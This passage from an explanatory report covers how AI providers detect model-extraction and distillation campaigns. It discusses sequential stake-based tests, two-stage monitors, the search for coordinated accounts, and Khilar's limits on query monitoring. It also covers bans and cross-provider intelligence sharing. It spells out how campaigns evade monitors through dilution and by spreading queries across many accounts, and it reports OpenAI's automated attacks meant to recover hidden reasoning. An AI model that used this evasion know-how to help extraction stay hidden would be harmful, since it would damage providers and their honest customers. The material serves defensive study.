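where A is 1 if a chosen event occurred and 0 otherwise, q is an upper estimate of how often the event occurs in honest traffic, and λ is the size of the bet. A provider could use the same formula for customers' queries. In the earlier example, q is 10 per cent. With λ = 0.5, a request for a worked solution multiplies the stake by 1.45 and any other query multiplies it by 0.95. For an honest customer, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1. These factors equal the likelihood ratios in Wald's test, so the evidence per query is the same.

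The monitor doesn't need the thief's rate of 14.5 per cent in advance. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues choose λ from earlier responses only and set it to zero unless the event has occurred at a rate above q. They run seven such bets on events of different severity and average the stakes, so they don't have to guess which event an attacker will cause most often.

The estimate of q has to allow for chance in the calibration data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues calibrated each model on 125 honest responses and used a high-confidence upper bound on q, so even an event that never occurred in those responses would have a q of about 5.6 per cent. This makes false alarms less likely, but an attack that causes the event less often than that will go unnoticed.

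In their tests, each stream had 250 responses and the allowed false-alarm probability was 1 per cent. None of the honest streams raised an alarm on any of four models. The test caught every stream of the simpler attack, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. For comparison, they also tried raising an alarm at the first token that an existing single-token classifier rated dangerous. This rule flagged at least 98 per cent of honest streams and missed the simpler attack completely.

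The stake-based test did less well when the attacker leaked only in places where honest differences were common. It caught the faster leaks on two models but almost none on the other two. The researchers reused a limited set of responses to build the 1,000 streams for each model, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be with 1,000 separate customers.

The guarantee doesn't require successive queries to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves this for a related test of a deployed system's successes and failures. The probability of a failure may depend on everything before it, as long as it never exceeds the reference rate. For a model provider, this means an honest customer's rate must stay at or below q. If an honest customer starts a new project and asks for worked solutions in 14.5 per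 cent of queries, the stake will grow just as it does for a thief.

Stronger protection against false alarms can also delay the alert. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a weekly check at a 1 per cent threshold typically caught an undisguised campaign in the first week. A test that limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent took three weeks. By then, a small model trained on the answers had gained 12.7 points on a mathematics test, compared with 8.8 at the time of the earlier alert.

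The delay came partly from the calibration data. The test converted each week's rank among past honest scores into evidence, and with 320 past scores even the highest rank gave only about 2.24 nats. An alert needed ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which takes three weeks at that rate. With an allowed error of 0.1 per cent, it would take four weeks.

### Cheap scores on every query, expensive ones on a trigger

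Updating a running total takes almost no computing, so a provider can do it at every query. Comparing whole windows takes more. Liu, Guo and Dong measured about 0.31 seconds to score one window of 1,500 queries against 20 batches of honest traffic. For the account with 50,000 queries a day, checking every 1,000 queries would take 16 seconds of computing a day, and checking at every query would take 4.4 hours. With five reference batches instead of 20, the time fell to 0.18 seconds per window, while average detection fell only from 90.5 to 90.3 per cent.

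The compute needed to retrain a proxy model depends even more on the schedule, because each check processes the account's entire history again. For a customer with a million queries, checking every 50,000 queries means processing about 10 million records in total, while checking every 1,000 means processing about 500 million. The provider could instead retrain after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 queries and so on, which takes only about 2 million records by the time the account passes a million queries. But the later gaps are hundreds of thousands of queries long, so the provider would need a separate check to catch a thief who takes over an old account.

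A two-stage monitor updates a score that takes little compute at every query and runs a more compute-intensive check only when that score passes a limit. QUEEN works similarly. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* classes it as a session-dynamic defence, which follows a user's queries continuously and intervenes only when they become suspicious.

If f_1 and f_2 are the false-positive rates of the two stages, and d_1 and d_2 their detection rates, then for independent errors the combined rates are

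false-positive rate = f_1 × f_2 and detection rate = d_1 × d_2.

Suppose the low-compute score flags 5 per cent of honest windows and 90 per cent of extraction windows, and the high-compute check flags 2 per cent of honest windows and 90 per cent of extraction windows. Together they flag 0.1 per cent of honest windows and 81 per cent of extraction windows. The high-compute check runs on only about one window in 20.

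The errors are more likely to be independent if the stages measure different things. For instance, the first stage could measure similarity between queries, and the second could measure how much a proxy model learns from the answers.

The expensive check normally runs only on windows that the cheap check flags, so it can't catch an extraction that the cheap check missed. The provider should therefore also run it on a small random sample of the windows that passed. If this turns up extraction, the provider can estimate how much the cheap check is missing. Random timing also makes the schedule harder to predict.

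Faster checks are of little use if nobody acts on the alerts promptly. The account with 50,000 queries a day sends 1,000 in about 29 minutes, but if staff take eight hours to respond to an alert, the account collects another 16,700 answers. Checking at every query would prevent at most 1,000 of the total. The provider would gain more by slowing the account automatically until someone has reviewed it.

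### Extra checks after a model launch

A fixed schedule can also be too slow when the provider releases a new model. Anthropic says that when it released one during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An account that sends 50,000 queries a day and moves half of them could collect 25,000 answers from the new model before the next daily check.

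Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic did not say how many of the more than 13 million exchanges had taken place by then, so the case doesn't show how quickly its monitoring detected the campaign.

For the first days after a launch, a provider could count queries to the new model separately, because older queries would dilute them in a window that covered all models. It could then run the check after every 100 queries to the new model. But the account that sends 25,000 queries a day to that model would be checked 250 times a day, and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per check would produce an average of 2.5 false alarms daily. A running total such as CUSUM avoids most of these false alarms, and the provider doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled check.

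The honest rates that any such test relies on are also least reliable at a launch, because the provider has no past traffic for the new model. It could use traffic from the first days of earlier launches as a reference, with known extraction removed. Until it has enough traffic from the new model to recalibrate, it should use the extra alerts to choose accounts for review, not to ban them automatically.

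## Accounts that act together

Checking single accounts more often does little against an extraction spread across thousands of accounts. In the Moonshot relay, 5,380 accounts together sent about 30,000 requests a day, but the average account sent about six. To score such traffic, a provider has to work out which accounts serve the same extraction and pool their answers, then treat these coordinated accounts as one customer.

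### Searching for the group that has learned most

There are far too many possible groups of accounts for a provider to compute an extraction status for each one. A service with 10,000 accounts has about 8 × 10^17 groups of five. A monitor that scored a million groups a second would need about 26,000 years to score them all.

Kesarwani and colleagues use a greedy search instead, which builds a single group step by step:

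1. The monitor computes the status of each account alone and selects the highest.
2. It pools the selected account's queries with those of each remaining account in turn, and adds the account that gives the highest joint status.
3. It repeats the second step, pooling everything selected so far, until the group has the desired size.

For a group of five among 10,000 accounts, this takes 49,990 calculations. With the information-gain method, each calculation requires training a decision tree on the pooled queries. With the coverage method, the monitor only merges stored ranges, taking the lower minimum and the higher maximum for each feature.

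The search is fast, but it can miss the best group. Suppose a leaf of the owner's tree covers ages from 0 to 50 and incomes from 0 to 100, and three accounts have sent queries to it.

| Accounts | Ages covered | Incomes covered | Share of the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10–40 | 20–70 | 30% |
| B | 0–20 | 0–40 | 16% |
| C | 25–50 | 60–100 | 20% |
| A and B | 0–40 | 0–70 | 56% |
| A and C | 10–50 | 20–100 | 64% |
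| B and C | 0–50 | 0–100 | 100% |

The search starts with A, which has the highest status on its own, then adds C and reports 64 per cent. It never tries B and C together, although that pair could reconstruct the whole leaf.

Kesarwani and colleagues tested the search on ten accounts that all ran the path-finding attack on a decision tree. After 1,000 queries from each account, the coverage status was 28 per cent for a single account, 51 per cent for a group of three and 69 per cent for a group of five. An owner with a threshold of 50 per cent would have received a warning about the group of three but not about any single account. The group of five sent five times as many queries as one account but reached only about two and a half times its status, because the accounts' queries overlapped.

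All ten accounts were attackers, so the search was not tested on telling attackers from honest customers. Joint status measures what a group could learn by pooling its answers, and B and C in the example might be strangers who never share theirs. The search also returns a group even when no one is extracting a model. If only one in a billion honest groups of five had a status above 69 per cent, 10,000 honest accounts would still contain about 800 million groups above that level. A useful threshold therefore has to be higher than the highest scores among honest groups.

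### How legitimate users coordinate

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, by the independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar, starts from this comparison. In its model, the provider sees every query that a population of accounts sends in a week. Some of the accounts are coordinated, but the provider doesn't know which or how many, and has no payment, network or device data linking them.

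Legitimate users coordinate too, usually without meaning to. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. Khilar calls the resulting limit on detection the benign-coordination barrier. If α is the share of legitimate weeks in which the provider accepts a false alarm, the barrier is

B = the smallest τ for which P(highest score of any legitimate group in a week ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α.

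Suppose the highest-scoring legitimate group exceeds 4.0 in one week out of 100. With α = 1 per cent, the barrier is 4.0. A campaign that scores 3.5 goes unnoticed, even if most legitimate groups score around 1. The provider can measure the barrier without having seen an attack.

Khilar also proves that no monitor can detect some campaigns reliably from queries alone. The proof has three premises:

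- a legitimate group of the same size appears in a given week with probability π;
- when it appears, its queries follow the same joint distribution as those of the coordinated accounts;
- its queries are independent of everyone else's that week.

Under these premises, any monitor with a false-alarm rate of at most α per week detects the campaign in at most α/π of the weeks it runs. A week with the campaign looks exactly like a legitimate week in which the similar group appears. Legitimate weeks with that group make up a share π of all legitimate weeks, so a monitor that flagged more than α/π of them would exceed its false-alarm limit on those weeks alone.

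The strength of the result depends on π. With α = 1 per cent, the limit on detection is 2 per cent if a similar legitimate group appears in 50 per cent of weeks, and 20 per cent if one appears in 5 per cent of weeks. If one appears in 1 per cent of weeks or fewer, the formula sets no limit.

The second premise is the hardest to meet. A relay may nearly meet it, because real users write its prompts. But a relay that mixes many users' conversations in one account, or forwards only the most valuable requests, might differ from ordinary accounts. Khilar didn't simulate relays and calls this the most important remaining experiment. The proof also covers only monitors that use the queries alone, so it doesn't apply to a provider that knows who paid for the accounts.

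### From a small difference to a detection time

A campaign that stays below the barrier every week can still be detected over time. If the weekly scores are independent and the campaign continues, the best sequential test needs an average of ln(1/α) / D weeks, the same formula as for a single account but with D measured per week. With α = 1 per cent, a difference of 1.5 nats a week takes about three weeks to detect, and one of 0.1 nats takes 46.

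How large D can be depends on how often the coordinated accounts ask about the subject they want to copy. If a share p of legitimate queries concerns that subject, and a share c of the campaign's does, the evidence per query in the case hardest to detect is

d = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)).

In the chat logs that Khilar used, 1.48 per cent of legitimate queries were about the mathematics in question. If the share in a group of accounts were 3 per cent, d would be about 0.006 nats, and a monitor given the list of accounts to watch would need about 750 queries to detect the difference.

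For small differences, this formula leads to a square-root law. Let m = n(c − p) be the number of extra queries on the subject among n queries in total. When c is close to p, the evidence from all n queries is about m² / (2p(1 − p)n). Setting this equal to ln(1/α) gives the largest excess that could escape such a monitor:

m ≈ √(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α)).

Over twelve weeks at 1,640 queries a week, legitimate users would send about 291 queries on the subject, and the monitor would detect an excess of more than about 51. Longer observation helps the provider because, with four times as much traffic, the largest excess that could go undetected would only double, and its share of all queries would fall from 0.26 to 0.13 per cent.

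Khilar derives a second limit for a real provider, which doesn't know which accounts to watch. In the logs, 0.25 per cent of accounts concentrated on the subject, equivalent to 250 in a population of 100,000. Over twelve weeks, an ideal monitor that could tell each account's type would notice an increase of about 14 such accounts. Both limits assume perfect knowledge of legitimate traffic, so a real monitor will miss more than they suggest.

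### Tests on real chat traffic

Khilar's most reliable monitor, called hollowed selection, looks for accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same direction. It takes six steps each week:

1. The monitor passes every query through a sentence encoder and summarises each account's results in one vector.
2. The monitor subtracts what the traffic of the previous four weeks would predict, so that asking about a popular topic doesn't count as unusual.
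3. For every pair of accounts, it computes the cosine between their remaining vectors. This is 1 if both depart from normal in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated.
4. It arranges the cosines in a square table, with zeros where an account would meet itself, and uses the table's leading eigenvector to pick the accounts that share the strongest common direction.
5. It scores this group by comparing how closely its queries concentrate on a broad topic with how many are near-duplicates.
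6. It raises an alert if the score exceeds the level that only 1 per cent of windows from past weeks exceeded.

The zeros in step 4 are the "hollow" part, and they prevent one user who asks only about chemistry from dominating the result. An earlier version, the two-scale test, keeps the entries that step 4 sets to zero and gives more weight to accounts that depart further from normal. A third version, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

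Khilar used data from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised network address as an account. Khilar developed the monitors on 56 weeks of traffic from 98,331 addresses, then fixed every setting and ran them once on 17 later weeks. Each simulated campaign replaced 50 legitimate accounts and sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 per account, which matched the volume of typical users. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alert with the campaign present and none in the same window without it.

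The table shows the results for the 17 later weeks.

| Traffic added to the window | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms per window) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Extraction with generated mathematics questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, diluted by half with ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Legitimate mathematics benchmark from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
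| Legitimate mathematics benchmark from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The paper's summary reports that its monitor caught 86 to 100 per cent of such campaigns with a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent, which matches the undiluted mathematics row. The corresponding figure for monitors of single accounts, at most 1 per cent, comes from the development weeks, because Khilar didn't repeat that test on the later ones. The sample is also small, at 17 weeks, so even a monitor that caught a campaign in every week could have a true detection rate as low as 84 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

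On the development weeks, the two-scale test caught 93 per cent of mathematics campaigns, 62 per cent of programming campaigns and 1 per cent of campaigns with general instructions. The general campaigns resembled the mix of requests that ordinary users send.

Dilution reduced detection, but it also cut what a small student model gained from the same number of queries by 24 to 48 per cent. No simulated campaign that escaped all the monitors kept more than 42 per cent of the gain from an undiluted one. That estimate rests on one small model and 400 test problems, and the surviving gains were between 4 and 18 problems. Dilution caused no measurable loss in a model that already had the skill.

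These tests differ most from a live service in the share of accounts that are coordinated. The share was 14 to 50 per cent in the tests, but 50 coordinated accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05 per cent. Khilar found no monitor that worked with an acceptable false-alarm rate when the share was 2.5 per cent or below.

Among 10,000 accounts, hollowed selection picked a legitimate group instead of the 50 coordinated accounts, because several legitimate groups had stronger common directions. Random variation wasn't the main obstacle, since by the paper's formula 50 coordinated accounts in a population that size stand out from chance if their average cosine exceeds about 0.08, and theirs was 0.61. Multi-outlier selection could find the campaign among the 10,000 accounts, but only with a threshold that Khilar set using the test data. With thresholds a provider could set in advance, its lowest false-alarm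 rate was 5 per cent, on populations of 5,000 to about 7,500 accounts.

Legitimate coordination also changes over time. Khilar compared the strongest common pattern in real weeks with the pattern left after randomly shuffling queries among accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. A provider would have to keep measuring this ratio on its own logs, which contain business traffic that WildChat lacks. The provider should also keep a fixed set of old reference weeks alongside the current ones, because undetected extraction in the calibration weeks cut hollowed selection's detection rate from 98 to 32 per cent.

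### A customer who benchmarks from ten accounts

The last two rows of the table concern honest customers. Khilar simulated a team that ran the GSM8K mathematics problems from several accounts. Hollowed selection flagged the benchmark run from ten accounts as often as the undiluted extraction, so an alert has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the provider tell the two apart. With three accounts the ratio is about 3, which is still weak evidence.

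Broader benchmarks caused fewer alarms. On the development weeks, the two-scale test flagged 2 to 7 per cent of runs of MMLU, a benchmark that covers many subjects. The monitor responds to groups that concentrate on a topic most users seldom ask about, whatever the reason. A firm that tests a model's mathematics is therefore much more likely to be flagged than one that tests its general knowledge.

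Registration details may distinguish a firm with several accounts from an attacker with several accounts better than their prompts do. A firm usually has no reason to hide that its accounts belong together, so a provider could let it register them as one organisation and score them as one. If ten accounts with different names and payment details are running the same test, that is evidence of an attack, but not proof, since a firm's employees may have opened personal accounts for convenience.

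A provider can also slow a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and check whether other accounts take over its work, as in Khilar's simulation. The simulated provider compared the change in those accounts' traffic with the change it would have calculated under every other possible schedule. Twelve weeks allow 4,094 usable schedules, so a strong match with the actual schedule is unlikely to be chance, however much normal traffic drifts.

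Campaigns that moved their work to other accounts failed this test in every run where some of their accounts had escaped the flag. Campaigns that dropped the work instead of moving it lost 40 per cent of their throughput. But an honest team of 20 accounts also failed in 82 to 98 per cent of runs when it automatically shifted work away from accounts that had slowed down. The experiment takes three months. At the accuracy Khilar measured, the provider would slow between 16 and 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected.

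### Signals that link accounts

Providers normally try to link accounts by other evidence first. Khilar lists network, payment and device data, and notes that methods for finding groups of fake accounts on social media also use timing. Accounts that start and stop together, or share a payment card, may have the same operator even if their prompts look unrelated.

Linking accounts by a single shared signal links too many honest customers. 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing a network address, about 50,000 pairs will match by chance. Requiring a second, independent signal that is equally rare would reduce the expected number of chance matches to about 0.5. But real signals are seldom independent, because colleagues in one office may share both a network and a company card.

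Prompt patterns have been important for linking accounts in the published cases. Anthropic linked the accounts in the Alibaba campaign, its largest, because they all used one fixed prompt. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI noticed about 4,000 users in July and followed related patterns to a cluster of more than 15,000. A provider still has to rule out that the accounts share a legitimate owner.

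The two kinds of evidence work better together. Khilar gave the monitor 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, as partial payment or network data might, and added the 50 accounts whose queries departed from normal in the most similar direction. This recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where the monitor had trouble finding campaigns unaided. The test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, and it again used a threshold set with the test data.

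Linking accounts also solves the problem of short records. Together, the relay's accounts sent enough queries to fill about 200 windows of 1,500. The provider can compute a joint extraction status for linked accounts, apply one query cap to the whole group and keep one running total of evidence. If it links unrelated honest users by mistake, it will punish each of them for the others' queries.

### How fast providers ban accounts

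OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the activity in its July case by 28 July, three days after the peak but almost four weeks after the start. It banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and tightened its sign-up controls. According to Tom's Hardware, the company also worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts whose activity passed through their services.

Anthropic has reported bans within two hours in some cases, but a fast ban helps less if it covers only part of the group. When the two-scale test raised an alert on the development weeks, almost all the accounts it flagged were coordinated, but they made up only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign. Banning only those would leave at least two-thirds of the campaign's accounts working. The provider could delay the ban while it traces the others, but the accounts would keep collecting answers in the meantime. For the Moonshot relay, each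 day of delay would have meant about 30,000 more answers.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the company's defences as of November 2026, which include classifiers, model training, API controls and investigations of coordinated activity. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) dates the post to 20 November and reports that OpenAI attributed some of the attempts to copy its models' internal reasoning to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

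OpenAI's count of thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week measures enforcement, not the share of extraction the company catches. An operator who keeps replacing banned accounts adds to the count with each new ban. OpenAI also gives no error rate with the figure. If 1 per cent of 10,000 weekly actions were mistakes, they would affect 100 honest customers each week.

OpenAI also tested how well its newer models hide their reasoning by having automated attackers try to recover it. For reasoning behind an earlier prompt, the attackers' average success rate fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, OKdiario reports a fall from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. OpenAI ran these tests internally and chose the attackers. Large groups of accounts can also make up for a low success rate by trying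 more often. If these rates applied to each attempt, 15,000 accounts making one attempt each would still succeed about 30 times at 0.2 per cent, compared with about 8,100 times at 54 per cent.

The value of the hidden reasoning to a thief is less clear than this effort suggests. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a normal user sees, including summaries. OKdiario reports that the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it was ahead only at the largest amount of computing tested and behind at smaller amounts. A provider that protects only the reasoning therefore still has to watch for accounts that collect ordinary answers.

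### Sharing evidence between providers

Linking becomes harder when the accounts belong to different companies' services. Advisory AA26-251A, which the NSA, CISA and the FBI released on 8 September 2026, addresses this directly. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists three steps that it asks American AI companies to take:

- monitor for anomalous accounts, for query volumes on the scale of a large company, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription;
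- make subtle changes to the answers given to suspected distillers, to reduce their value for training;
- share intelligence so that model providers, cloud platforms and services that resell access can connect related activity.

The ratio of usage to subscription could expose a personal plan that a whole development team shares, but it would miss an account that sends six requests a day. The second step could give an honest researcher altered answers without their knowledge. Users had already complained about this with Claude Fable 5.

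The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique.

Companies already had a channel for the third step. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, says in *FMF Information-Sharing* that its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The threat information covers possible attackers, their methods and technical indicators of an attack. The Forum notes in a progress update that the agreement is voluntary. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model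 copying* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the three companies use the Forum to detect adversarial distillation.

The Forum asks for less than the agencies do. Its February 2026 issue brief on adversarial distillation describes the common methods and warns that detection is difficult because each method also has harmless uses. The brief doesn't recommend a metric, a threshold or a list of data to exchange. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that a single mechanism for all three could be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight.

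OpenAI published its report on the July campaign two months after disrupting it. A report that late can inform governments and customers, but other providers trying to find the same operators need the prompt patterns and network addresses while the accounts are still active. OpenAI says it shared its findings with the Forum and government channels, though press coverage doesn't include the date.

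Providers can share indicators such as a prompt template or a proxy's address without handing over customers' conversations, which matters to cloud platforms that have promised confidentiality. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly labels a benchmarking firm's template as a sign of distillation and others block it automatically, the firm could lose access to several models at once and have to appeal to each company separately. A provider that receives an indicator can avoid this by using it to choose accounts for its own review.
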